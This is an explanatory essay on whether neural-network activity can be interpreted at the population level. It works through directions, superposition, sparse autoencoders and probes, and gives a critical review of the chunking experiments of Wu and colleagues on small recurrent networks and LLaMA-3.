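# Whether the internal representations of neural networks can be interpreted at the population level

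## What does it mean to read a network at the population level?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another, and it learns how to do this from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens between the input and the output. Some of it studies what each small component does. Population-level interpretability instead looks for meaning in the pattern of activity across many components. Neuroscientists faced the same choice decades earlier between studying brain cells singly or in groups, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

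### Units, layers and activation vectors

Hinton (1989) described networks as collections of simple, neuron-like units, each with an activity level, that interact through weighted connections. The activity level is a single number. To compute it, a unit typically multiplies each incoming number by a weight learned in training, adds the products, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectifier, which replaces negative totals with zero. A layer is a set of units that perform this computation in parallel.

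Suppose a layer has four units and receives two positive numbers, x and y:

| Unit | Total before the rectifier | Activity for x = 2, y = 1 | Activity for x = 1, y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | x/2 + y | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | y − x | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | x − y | 1 | 0 |

The activation vector lists the values of all the units in a layer for one input. Here it is (2, 2, 0, 1) for the first input and (1, 2.5, 1, 0) for the second. Each vector is a point in a four-dimensional space, so one can treat the layer's activity geometrically. For instance, cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and 0.81 for these two. The same arithmetic applies to layers in large language models, which have thousands of units.

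Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input, computes an update and adds it back. If the stream is (1, 0.2, −0.5, 0) and a layer computes (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4), the next layer receives (1, 0.5, 0, 0.4). Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately, through a wide row of hidden units like the four in the table. In a transformer, "neuron" means one of these hidden units. Each hidden unit goes through its nonlinear function alone, which is some reason to treat it as a separate part. There is much less reason to treat an entry of the residual stream that way, because the layers mix the entries together before doing much else with them, so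 a meaningful quantity could as easily lie along a slanted direction as along one coordinate.

### What there is to read

A single neuron is the simplest thing to interpret. Watching unit 4 for long enough would reveal that it is positive exactly when x exceeds y. A direction is a weighted combination of units. To read it, one multiplies each unit's activity by its weight and adds the results, which is called taking the dot product. With weights (0, 0, −1, 1), the two vectors above give 1 and −1, which is x − y in both cases, as it would be for any input. Unit 4 alone loses the difference whenever y is larger, and unit 3 alone loses it whenever x is larger, so recovering it for every input takes both units. Neuroscientists call such a direction a coding dimension. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, point out that cells with no clear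 preference can contribute to one. They also describe recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, a visual area, in which the direction of the activity vector encodes what the object is and the vector's length predicts how well the viewer will remember it.

A region is a neighbourhood of points. In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) use regions called chunks, each defined on a subset of a layer's units. A vector belongs to a chunk if its squared distance from the chunk's mean, computed over that subset and divided by the number of units in the layer, is within a threshold. Suppose a layer has four units, and a chunk on units 1 and 2 has mean (2, 2) and threshold 0.1. The vector (2.4, 1.8, 0, 1) has a squared distance of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2, which divided by four is 0.05, so it is in the chunk. For the vector (1, 2.5, 1, 0), the result is about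 0.31, so it is not. The values of units 3 and 4 don't affect either result.

A manifold is a curve or curved surface along which some quantity varies smoothly. *The geometry of cognition*, a review of population methods in neuroscience (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026), gives examples from the brain, such as a ring for the direction in which an animal's head points and a line for the remembered frequency of a vibration. Others use the word more loosely. Ebitz and Hayden apply it to whatever part of the space the observed states occupy, and an essay in The Transmitter defines it as a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the population as a whole. Bayones and colleagues also require that the geometry recur across sessions, animals or splits of the data, that it have a curvature or topology that flat projections miss, and that it demonstrably constrain the activity. Where that evidence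 is missing, they speak only of a subspace, a flat slice through the space. The strict usage seems safer, since any cloud of points has some shape.

Finally, a trajectory is a path of states over time. In one experiment that Bayones and colleagues review, animals produced time intervals of different lengths, and activity in the medial frontal cortex followed much the same path each time, faster for short intervals and slower for long ones. The activity at a single moment would not reveal the path or the speed. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries its state forward, so its trajectory is the series of states across those steps. In a transformer, one can follow the trajectory from token to token or from layer to layer.

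Whichever of these objects an interpreter chooses, finding information in it does not show that the network uses that information. Suppose that the four-unit layer feeds a single output, equal to unit 1 plus unit 2. Units 3 and 4 then affect nothing, yet the direction (0, 0, −1, 1) still yields x − y without error. The same problem arises in brains. Many brain regions carry decodable information about the value of an option that an animal is considering. Their function may be to represent value for other regions to act on, but Ebitz and Hayden consider it just as probable that the signal is a by-product of the computations that produce the choice. The review by Bayones and colleagues describes a clearer case, in which animals watched moving coloured dots and had to judge either the motion or the colour, ignoring the other. The prefrontal cortex carried evidence about both on every trial,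 along separate directions, but only the relevant kind accumulated towards a decision. An experimenter could therefore have decoded colour during a motion trial even though it played no part in the animal's answer.

### From arm movements to the population doctrine

Colour vision is a familiar example of a population code. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* (Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a retina with three types of cone cell, light of any single wavelength excites all three types in different proportions. One cone's response doesn't identify the wavelength, because a dim light at the wavelength it is most sensitive to can excite it as much as a bright light at another wavelength. The three types' responses together define a point in a three-dimensional space, which identifies the colour.

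In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and his co-workers showed that something similar holds for movement. A neuron in the motor cortex fires fastest when the arm moves in one particular direction, its preferred direction, and the rate falls off gradually as the movement turns away, roughly as the cosine of the angle. Since the tuning is so broad, one cell gives only a vague indication of where the arm is going. Georgopoulos's method was to let every cell contribute an arrow along its preferred direction, as long as the change in its firing from baseline, and to add up the arrows. The sum is the population vector:

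P = Σ (rᵢ − bᵢ) cᵢ

where rᵢ is the firing rate of cell i, bᵢ its baseline and cᵢ its preferred direction.

Suppose four idealised cells prefer right, up, left and down, and each cell's firing rate varies by up to 10 spikes per second either side of a baseline of 20. For a movement 30 degrees above rightward, they fire at 28.7, 25, 11.3 and 15, which are changes of 8.7, 5, −8.7 and −5 from baseline. If each change is drawn as an arrow along its cell's preferred direction, with negative changes pointing the opposite way, the arrows add up to 17.3 rightward and 10 upward. Their sum points exactly 30 degrees above rightward, even though none of the four cells prefers that direction.

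The method predicts movements well, but its success does not show what the cells are for. Ebitz and Hayden remark that finding a representation of movement velocity cannot explain how the brain generates fast movements. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* argues that activity in motor cortex is better understood as the changing state of a system, in which each state produces the next, than as a representation of movement directions.

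Recordings from the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, seemed at first to support interpreting cells one at a time. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used electrodes implanted in eight patients to locate the source of their epilepsy. Of 993 recorded units (some of them single cells, others small clusters), 132 responded to at least one picture, and those responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures. One cell in the hippocampus fired about five spikes for each of the seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, compared with almost none at rest, and responded barely or not at all to the other 80 pictures. Another fired to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. In all, 51 of the 132 units responded in this way to quite different pictures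 of the same person, building, animal or object.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues explicitly declined to conclude from their recordings that one neuron can stand for one concept, although "Jennifer Aniston cells" later became shorthand for that idea. Some of their units responded to two different people, and half an hour of testing covers a tiny fraction of what a person can recognise. That they found a picture that activated a cell in so little testing suggests that each cell responds to several. The review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. A concept also depends on more than one cell. Ouellette, in *Finding the Concept That Is Jennifer Aniston in My Brain*, reports an estimate by Christof Koch, Quian Quiroga and others of 20,000 to 100,000 neurons per concept.

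Sampling is a further complication. In a later experiment, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 units responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of them also responded to the matching written name. Any of the cells that stayed quiet might have responded to a picture the patient was not shown. Such cells are also easy to miss because they fire so rarely. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) analysed a recording in which a cell that responded to the Taj Mahal accounted for 1% of the spikes on its wire. Its response could not be seen until software separated its spikes from those of its neighbours. The difference between these cells and those of the motor cortex seems to be one of degree, with a concept still represented by a pattern over many cells, but one in which most cells are silent.

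Ebitz and Hayden define the "population doctrine" as the belief that the population, not the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation. They credit it to Saxena and Cunningham (2019) but find the idea already in Donald Hebb's cell assemblies of the 1940s. It gained ground because electrodes can now record hundreds or thousands of cells at once, and because many cells outside the early sensory areas show mixed selectivity. Their firing depends on tangled combinations of stimulus, context and choice, so cataloguing them one by one explains little. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) uses the label "Hopfieldian" for the population view, which treats a neuron's firing as a projection of the population's state, rather like one shadow of a moving object.

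Taken strictly, the doctrine makes single neurons uninteresting, but more recent literature does not go that far. Bayones and colleagues regard single-cell and population descriptions as complementary, and note that in many sensory systems the tuning of single cells is still among the most direct accounts of the code. However, they deny that a clean population signal requires distinct types of cell. In a touch-processing area of the cortex, a faithful copy of a stimulus and a categorical version of it occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces, even though the cells formed a continuum rather than separate types.

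### Distributed representations and superposition

In AI, the same contrast dates back at least to *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). A local representation uses one unit for each entity, while a distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. Four units that are either on or off can represent four entities locally, but they can form sixteen patterns.

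Hinton and colleagues were interested mainly in generalisation, more than in the larger number of patterns. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it stores the fact by changing the connections that lead out of the units active for "chimpanzee". If the pattern for "gorilla" shares many of those units, the network's predictions about gorillas change too. In a local scheme, the gorilla unit would stay as it was, and the designer would have to add a process to extend the fact to gorillas. But when two entities are unrelated, the same overlap causes interference that corrupts both. Making their patterns perpendicular prevents this, but it also prevents generalisation between them.

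Distributed representations also make a network harder to read. A local unit provides what Hinton and colleagues call a "handle", a definite place to attach a name, which a distributed pattern lacks. But they warn that a local design can give a false sense of understanding if the network's behavior depends on a whole web of interacting influences. They also imagined different modules handling different kinds of thing, so that representations are "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

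Perpendicular patterns are in limited supply. A layer of n units has room for exactly n mutually perpendicular directions, and a network may have use for many more features than that. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. The smallest case can be worked by hand. Put three features into two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

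- f₁ = (1, 0)
- f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A set of features is stored as the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The dot product of the stored vector with a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the stored vector is (1, 0), and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two false readings are negative, so a rectifier sets them to 0, which recovers the strengths of all three features exactly from two numbers.

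If the first and second features are both active at strength 1, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The rectifier removes the negative reading, which leaves the correct two features at half their true strength. The error is worse when the strengths are unequal. If the first feature has strength 1 and the second 0.4, they read as 0.8 and −0.1, and the rectifier sets the second to zero. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the stored vector is zero.

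So superposition helps only when features seldom occur together. If each of the three is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.7% of inputs, and the network gains a third feature with very little interference. If each is active half the time, two or more are active together on half of all inputs. Features interfere less in larger spaces. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 in magnitude, compared with −0.5 in the example, which leaves room for far more than 1,000 features with slight interference between any two.

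The example also shows why superposition would make single units hard to interpret. The first coordinate takes the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features, so it responds to all of them. Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic, and superposition is a natural explanation for them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats polysemanticity as an established obstacle to reading networks neuron by neuron, though work from 2026 disputes how common polysemantic neurons are.

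### Dictionaries, probes and interventions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that an investigator trains on the activation vectors of the first to try to undo superposition. Its encoder turns a vector h into a much longer list of strengths, z = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU is the rectifier. Its decoder rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions, one for each entry in the list, weighted by those strengths. The collection of directions is called the dictionary. Training minimises the error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. For the two-dimensional example, a good dictionary would have three entries, f₁, f₂ and f₃, and the investigator would name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it. But if the first two features often occur together, a fourth entry pointing along (0.5, 0.87) can rebuild their joint vector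 with a total strength of 1, where the two true features need 2. Using the fourth entry incurs a smaller penalty, so the dictionary acquires an entry that represents two features occurring together rather than a single feature.

Probing starts instead with a property of interest. The investigator collects inputs that have it and inputs that lack it, then trains a simple classifier, usually a single direction and a threshold, to tell the two groups apart from their activation vectors. Good accuracy on held-out inputs means that the information is easy to extract from the activations. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations and not causal variables, as the four-unit layer shows. Probes with weights (0, 0, −1, 1) and (1.5, −1, 0, 0) both recover x − y every time, but one reads units that have no effect on the output, while the other reads the two units that determine it.

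Telling them apart requires a causal intervention, in which one changes the internal activity and observes whether the output changes as the reading predicts. One can set units to zero, add a direction to the vector, or transplant activity recorded on another input. Suppose the layer has input (2, 1), for which the output is 4, and we give units 3 and 4 the values they had for input (1, 2). The first probe now reports that y is larger, but the output is still 4. If we transplant units 1 and 2 instead, the output becomes 3.5. In a small recurrent network that predicts the next letter in a sequence, Wu and colleagues replaced the internal state with one from another point in the sequence, and the predicted letter changed accordingly. However, interventions can create states the network never enters. Adding the direction (0, 0, −1, 1) twice to (2, 2, 0, 1) gives (2, 2, −2, 3), but a rectified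 unit cannot have an activity of −2. If the output changes after such an intervention, the cause may simply be that the intervention disrupted the network's computation.

Whether networks can be interpreted at the population level is therefore two questions. The first is whether directions, regions or manifolds in a trained network correspond dependably to something a person can name. The Reflection Hypothesis of Wu and colleagues, that population activity mirrors regularities in the training data, is one way of answering yes. The second is whether finding such structure is enough to understand the network. By Sharkey and colleagues' demanding standard, understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. Answering yes to the first question does not settle the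 second. For example, someone who can read x − y perfectly from the four-unit layer gets 1 for both (2, 1) and (5, 4), but the network outputs 4 for the first and 11.5 for the second.

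## Do recurring activity patterns match regularities in the training data?

People handle large amounts of sensory input by grouping parts that often occur together, such as the letters of a familiar word, and treating each group as one thing. Psychologists call this chunking. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) proposed applying it to artificial networks in *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability*. If a network's activity also contains recurring groups, and these correspond to things that recur in the data, an investigator could describe the activity as a sequence of chunks instead of thousands of separate numbers.

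According to the Reflection Hypothesis in the February 2025 paper, the path that activity follows through a well-trained network should resemble the structure of its training data. Part of the motivation was evidence that quite different models end up with similar representations, perhaps because they learn from similar data. At the end of the year, Wu and colleagues presented a longer version at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as a challenge to the view that networks are black boxes. They stressed that the patterns are visible in the raw activity, without processing by a second network such as an SAE.

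The weak form of the hypothesis is almost guaranteed to be true, because a network's activity is a fixed function of its input. The same text always produces the same activity, even before training. The hypothesis becomes substantive if we add that the pattern recurs in different contexts, that training produces it, and that the rest of the network uses it. Experiments support these three claims to very different degrees.

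### What a chunk is and how to find one

In symbols, the test for whether an activation vector h belongs to a chunk is

‖h_C − m‖² / d ≤ Δ

where d is the number of units in the layer, h_C holds the vector's values on the chunk's units C, m is the average of those values over all the occurrences of some pattern, such as the word "cheese", and Δ is the threshold. Looking only at the units in C, this is a ball of radius √(dΔ) around m. In the full space the region is more like a cylinder, because the remaining units can take any value at all. Membership is all or nothing, whereas the reading along a direction comes in degrees.

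Wu and colleagues describe three methods for finding chunks. One of them, discrete sequence chunking, suits small networks. It sorts each unit's values into a few numbered levels, so the state of a 12-unit network at one moment becomes a string of 12 digits, and the network's trajectory becomes a sequence of strings. The method then merges the most common pairs of adjacent strings into longer items, rewrites the sequence using them, and repeats until nothing more merges. Some tokenizers build words out of letters in the same way. A chunk can span several time steps.

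Population averaging is for large networks, where the investigator already knows which pattern to look for. Suppose a layer has four units and "cheese" occurs three times in a training text:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| Second occurrence | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Third occurrence | 1.1 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 1.9 |
| Average | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 2.0 |
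| Largest deviation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The method keeps the units that stay within a chosen tolerance of their average at every occurrence. With a tolerance of 0.2, units 1, 2 and 4 qualify, and the centre of the chunk is (1.1, 0.5, 2.0) on those three. The threshold Δ comes from the training occurrence furthest from the centre. The second occurrence is the furthest and differs from it by 0.1 on each of the three units, so Δ = (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 0.0075.

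Suppose a new text produces the vector (1.2, 0.5, 3.0, 1.9). This gives 0.02/4 = 0.005, so the method classifies it as "cheese" despite the unusual value of unit 3. The vector (0.3, 0.5, −0.1, 2.0), produced by some other word, gives 0.16, which is above Δ, so it is not classified as "cheese". With a tolerance of 2, all four units would have qualified and Δ would have risen to about 0.26. The first vector would then have fallen outside, at about 2.4 because of unit 3, and the second, still at 0.16, would have counted as "cheese".

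So the tolerance matters a good deal. Wu and colleagues try 40 values, starting at 2 and shrinking by a fifth each time, and keep the one that gives the most hits and the fewest false alarms on the training text. Δ is always large enough to include every occurrence in the training text, so this search can only reduce false alarms, and misses appear only on new text.

Population averaging has two weaknesses. First, it can produce an average that the activity doesn't cluster around. If a unit is at 0 for half the occurrences of a word and at 2 for the other half, its average is 1, a value it never takes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the method to do worse where a network has several states for one word in different contexts. Second, although the method is meant to work at the population level, it chooses units one at a time and so depends rather heavily on single units holding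 steady. Suppose two units take the values (0, 2), (2, 0) and (1, 1) at three occurrences of a word. Neither unit qualifies under a tight tolerance, but their sum is always 2, which an ordinary probe would find.

When nobody has labelled the patterns, unsupervised chunk discovery learns a dictionary of K vectors, D₁ to D_K, from M recorded activation vectors, X₁ to X_M. Training minimises

L = −(1/M) Σₘ maxₖ cos(Dₖ, Xₘ)

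The method finds the entry most similar to each recorded vector and turns that entry towards the vector. If two entries point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (3, 4) has cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 with them, so the method turns the second entry slightly towards it. Cosine similarity ignores length, so (0.3, 0.4) would have the same effect. A chunk of this kind is therefore a direction over all the units, although Wu and colleagues define a chunk in their conference slides as a ball over some of them. Unlike in an SAE, a single entry has to represent the whole vector.

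### Small networks and a known pattern

The first tests used recurrent networks with 12 hidden units, trained to predict the next letter of an artificial sequence. In one sequence, the word ABCD repeated without a break. In another, it appeared occasionally in a run of Es, and in a third, among random Es, Fs and Gs. After training, Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern of activity each time ABCD appeared. They averaged the activity over all occurrences of ABCD to make a template of 12 units by four time steps. During ABCD, the activity stayed very close to the template, and a simple threshold on the deviation could distinguish ABCD from everything else.

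This result is expected from the way the network updates its state. According to the appendix, the new state is a weighted sum of the current letter and the previous state, plus a constant, with no rectifier or other nonlinear function. Each letter therefore leaves a trace in the state, which later updates transform. As long as these traces fade, two moments with the same recent letters will have nearly the same state, whatever the weights are.

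Discrete sequence chunking then turned the states into strings, and a look-up table matched each string to the letter that the network was receiving at the time. On test data the table recovered the letter without error. A sample from the network trained on ABCD among Es looks like this:

| Letter | State of the 12 units |
|---|---|
| A | 221103343111 |
| B | 213211131132 |
| C | 144304324321 |
| D | 040322404444 |
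| E | 300000000020, 340432012022, 032010212204 and nine others |

The current letter is one of the two inputs to the state, so decoding it perfectly is easy. Wu and colleagues presume that the network creates the twelve strings for E to distinguish Es in different contexts. But if ABCD appears at random, the number of Es since the last ABCD doesn't help predict the next letter. Fading traces of ABCD would explain the extra strings at least as well, in which case the strings reflect the history of the input but are of no use for the task.

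To test whether the states affect the output, the experimenters replaced one state with another, which they call grafting. They began with a network that had just received A after a run of Es and was about to predict B. When they inserted the state for A and supplied the letter B, the network predicted C. With the state for C and the letter D, it predicted E. Both predictions were correct, but the experimenters had changed the letter along with the state. Since C follows every B in these sequences, the new letter alone may have been enough. Changing the state and the letter separately would have shown whether the state affected the prediction.

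In a second, harder grafting experiment, two identical networks learned the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, again among Es, and then trained on a new word, ABCDLMN, which joins ABCD to the last three letters of JKLMN. No letter occurs in more than one of the old words, so within a word the current letter always determines the next. The only difficulty is at the join, where L now follows D but the networks had learned to predict E. Wu and colleagues left one network alone. In the other, each time D arrived, they substituted the state that goes with K in JKLMN, from which the network predicts L. This network predicted the new sequence more accurately than the unaltered one.

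The result is decent evidence that a state learned in one word can serve the same function in another. It is much weaker evidence of composition, the ability to build new things from familiar parts. Most of the difficulty in composition is finding where the parts join and which state belongs there, and the experimenters supplied both every time.

### Trained and untrained networks

If training is responsible for the patterns, an untrained network should lack them. Wu and colleagues compared the two on a vocabulary of CDAB, AB and ABCD among Es, in ten runs with different random starting weights. The words overlap on purpose. After CD at the start of CDAB comes AB, but after CD at the end of ABCD comes E, so a good predictor has to tell one CD from the other by what went before. (The February paper explained the idea with AB instead. That example doesn't quite work, since AB and ABCD both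 begin after a run of Es and no network could distinguish them until the next letter arrives. The NeurIPS version switched to CD.)

The trained networks had more distinct states and a larger dictionary of recurring chunks than the untrained ones. Dividing a trained network's trajectory into these chunks gave about as many pieces as there were words in the sequence. An untrained network's trajectory gave fewer pieces, which Wu and colleagues take to mean that it was more regular.

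That last finding fits poorly with a simple version of the hypothesis, because recurring patterns were there before training, and training made the activity less repetitive. Learning seems to add extra states that distinguish identical letters calling for different predictions. This would be a more interesting kind of mirroring, because the statistics of the sequence require those distinctions. But the comparison is based on counts, so it shows that trained networks have more states, not that the extra ones separate the CD of CDAB from the CD of ABCD. The trained dictionary was also larger than the true vocabulary. Wu and colleagues suggest that a network may have several chunks for one word, but they concede that the method may have sorted the units' values into too many levels.

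The last test in this series varied the structure of the training data. Starting from the letters A to D, the experimenters repeatedly joined two existing words to make a new one, so that each round added a level of nesting. They drew the letter E 80% of the time and divided the remaining 20% randomly among the words. Networks trained on more deeply nested sequences had more and longer chunks. This fits the hypothesis, but each round also enlarged the vocabulary. A control with the same number of words but no nesting would show whether the networks respond to the nesting or only to the larger vocabulary.

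### "Cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake"

The same researchers also studied a real language model, LLaMA-3-8B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 entries, which the researchers call neurons, though they are not MLP hidden units. The first evidence comes from plots of the first 50 entries across all layers. Two occurrences of "cheese" look alike in these plots, even though the tokenizer encoded them differently, while the word "ingredient" looks different.

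Wu and colleagues then used population averaging to find chunks for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" in a paragraph about cheesecake, and tested them on a second paragraph. In every layer, the chunks detected their own words with many hits and few false alarms, without confusing the three words. The February paper adds that early layers gave more faithful results than later ones, probably because later layers distinguish more between contexts. The NeurIPS version omits this remark and describes the results as good throughout.

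The test is easier than it sounds because the two paragraphs are close to paraphrases of each other. Both call cheese and cake "a match made in heaven", describe a crust of graham crackers, and end by calling cheesecake a testament to something. Good results on the second paragraph are therefore weak evidence of how well the chunks would work on a news report or a novel.

A more basic difficulty is that a repeated word usually ends in the same token each time. The model starts by looking up a fixed vector for each token, which is why decoding at this stage is usually perfect, according to the appendix. Each layer then adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so the token's identity can still be recovered some layers later. This would also be true of a transformer with random weights. Similar activity in the early layers for two occurrences of "cheese" is therefore expected from the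 architecture alone, whether or not the model has anything worth calling a concept. The drop in later layers, where the word has been processed further, also fits this explanation.

The objection doesn't apply to some of the comparisons. If the tokenizer splits "cheesecake" so that it ends in the same token as "cake", then attention has to bring in information from an earlier token to tell the two words apart. The experimenters also looked for chunks up to two positions after a word, which would be a memory of it, and up to two positions before, which would be a prediction. They found both, in subsets of the residual stream that differed from the one for the word itself, and the subset for a prediction was smaller. These chunks can't come directly from the word's own token, although neighbouring words may be enough to identify it, because the phrase "cheese and cake" occurs repeatedly in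 both paragraphs.

In the February paper, Wu and colleagues compared trained with untrained networks only for the 12-unit recurrent ones, so the language-model tests lack an untrained baseline. Running the same procedure on a LLaMA with random weights would have shown how much of the decoding comes from learning, and it would have taken very little work.

Wu and colleagues extended the method to the 100 most common words in English, using an essay about human connection for training and one about life's choices for testing. Chunks for words with specific meanings predicted better than chunks for prepositions. The researchers suspect that the model has many states for a word like "in", depending on the context, and that averaging blurs them together. If so, the method works worst on words whose role depends most on context.

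The NeurIPS version repeated this test on three smaller models with different designs. T5-small has one part that processes the input text and another that generates the output. RWKV (169 million parameters) is a recurrent network and Mamba (130 million) is a state-space model, and both carry a running state from token to token. Wu and colleagues report that population averaging worked on all three, so the result is unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of LLaMA. The objection about tokens remains, because these models also begin by looking up a vector for each token.

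The February paper uses "pattern" or "signal" where the NeurIPS version often uses "concept", although the algorithm is the same. The tests so far establish that "cheese" and "cake" are patterns or signals, but not that they are concepts.

### Chunks against a sparse autoencoder

In the NeurIPS paper, Wu and colleagues also compared population averaging with an SAE that other researchers had trained on LLaMA-3. For each word, they took the SAE's most active latents (entries in its list of strengths), set a threshold for each on the training text, and used them as detectors on the test text. The chunks did better than what they call "the best SAE latents".

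The comparison favored population averaging, which had the labels for each word and could choose any subset of 4,096 entries to fit them. The SAE learned its dictionary without those labels, and each detector used only one latent. An SAE might easily have one latent for cheese in recipes and another for cheese in metaphors, neither of which would catch every occurrence. The latent most active on "cheese" might also respond to food in general and produce false positives. A fairer comparison would have given a classifier several latents to combine. A linear probe on the raw activity, trained with the same labels, would have been an even more natural comparison, since population averaging is itself a kind of probe.

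### Stories with the same plot

The token objection does not apply to one experiment. In their NeurIPS paper, Wu and colleagues tested whether population averaging could detect a schema, the plot shared by a set of very short stories. In each story, somebody goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. In one, the narrator buys a muffin at a bakery, walks to a park, takes a bite and smiles. People also eat in the control stories, but the plot is different. For instance, somebody microwaves leftovers and eats them on the couch while looking at a phone.

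The experimenters used 20 schema stories and 13 controls for training, then 18 new schema stories and 15 new controls for testing. They looked only at the full stop that ends the sentence, which is the same token in both groups. The chunk was active there in the schema stories but not in the controls, so its activity must depend on information from earlier in the sentence.

Exactly what it gathered is less certain, because the schema stories share wording as well as a plot. They tend to open with "I went to" and a shop, include a verb such as "bought" or "ordered", and close with a smile or a word of approval. A control story about microwaving leftovers has no shop or purchase. A detector that responded to a few of these words would therefore pass the test without representing the order of events. Controls with the same events in the wrong order would have been a much stricter test.

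*Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which trains SAEs on passages instead of single tokens, uses a stricter criterion. It counts a feature as high-level only if at least six of ten strong examples, all from different documents, share a stable meaning or function, and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern, would pick out the examples just as well. The schema test had no such check for surface rules.

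The sample is also small, and the experiment tested only one schema. Even if the chunk had detected all 18 schema stories and none of the 15 controls, the results would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 81% or a false-alarm rate as high as 22%. The experiment is the best sign so far that chunks can capture something more abstract than words, but it needs to be repeated with many plots and better controls.

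### Grafting and freezing words

In their plain-language summary, Wu and colleagues also say that a chunk should predict what the model will do next, a requirement missing from their formula. Decoding can't establish that a chunk meets this requirement, as the four-unit layer example showed.

The experimenters also intervened in LLaMA. They grafted a word's chunk into the model by setting the chunk's units, at one token of a prompt, to their average values for that word. Asked how it was doing, the unmodified model replied that it was a young man studying law. With the chunk for "cake" grafted in, it began discussing how sweet cakes are, and with the chunk for "cheese" it said it was talking about cheese. Wu and colleagues reported that in a larger test (N = 100), grafting steered the model "for many concepts and query types".

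The units in a chunk therefore affect the model's output, and they contain enough information about the word for later layers to use. Decoding alone can't show this. How much more the result shows depends on the size of the chunk. If the chunk covers most of the residual stream, grafting it into an early layer is close to typing "cheese" into the prompt, which would naturally lead the model to write about cheese.

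In freezing, the reverse test, the experimenters set the units in a chunk to zero and gave the model prompts designed to draw out the word. Wu and colleagues report that this can make the model avoid the word. However, zero is not a neutral value for a unit that is normally at 2, and zeroing many units at once may push the model into a state it never enters by itself. Zeroing a random subset of the same size, and checking that the model can still produce other words, would distinguish removing "cheese" from general damage.

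### A dictionary from *Emma*

All the LLaMA tests described so far started from labels people had chosen. For the unsupervised method, the experimenters ran LLaMA on Jane Austen's *Emma* one sentence at a time and learned a separate dictionary of 2,000 entries for each layer. They could then describe the model's processing as a sequence of dictionary entries. In early layers, commas tended to match the same entries as other commas, and adjectives the same entries as other adjectives. In later layers, the matches within each group diverged.

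To interpret the entries, Wu and colleagues used a program to tag the first 5,000 words of the corpus with parts of speech, then looked for the entry that correlated best with each tag. Some correlations were very strong, and the researchers describe certain entries as "purely responsible" for one tag, such as the tag for possessive nouns. The correlations were highest in early layers and persisted into later ones.

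These results are suggestive, but the best match out of 2,000 will often look good by chance. If a tag occurs only once or twice in the sample, an entry that happens to match those few words will correlate with it almost perfectly. The experimenters checked the entries on the same novel they had learned them from, so they had no new text to expose such coincidences. The possessive example may also be trivial, because the tagset gives the ending 's its own tag, and an entry for that one token would match the tag exactly. *Beyond Token Scale* avoids relying on best matches by averaging its interpretability score over 1,000 sampled features, including those whose explanations fit nothing.

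The appendix also reports how closely activations match dictionary entries, which matters for the larger aim of reading a model as a sequence of chunks. In the tenth layer, the cosine similarity between an activation vector and its best-matching entry was typically about 0.5. That is far higher than for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which usually have similarities below 0.05. But the matching entry accounts for only a quarter of the vector's squared length (0.5² = 0.25). Some of the missing three quarters may be unimportant, but some could be the context that distinguishes one comma from another. This dictionary is a long way from "turning the black box transparent", the phrase used in the slides by Wu and colleagues.

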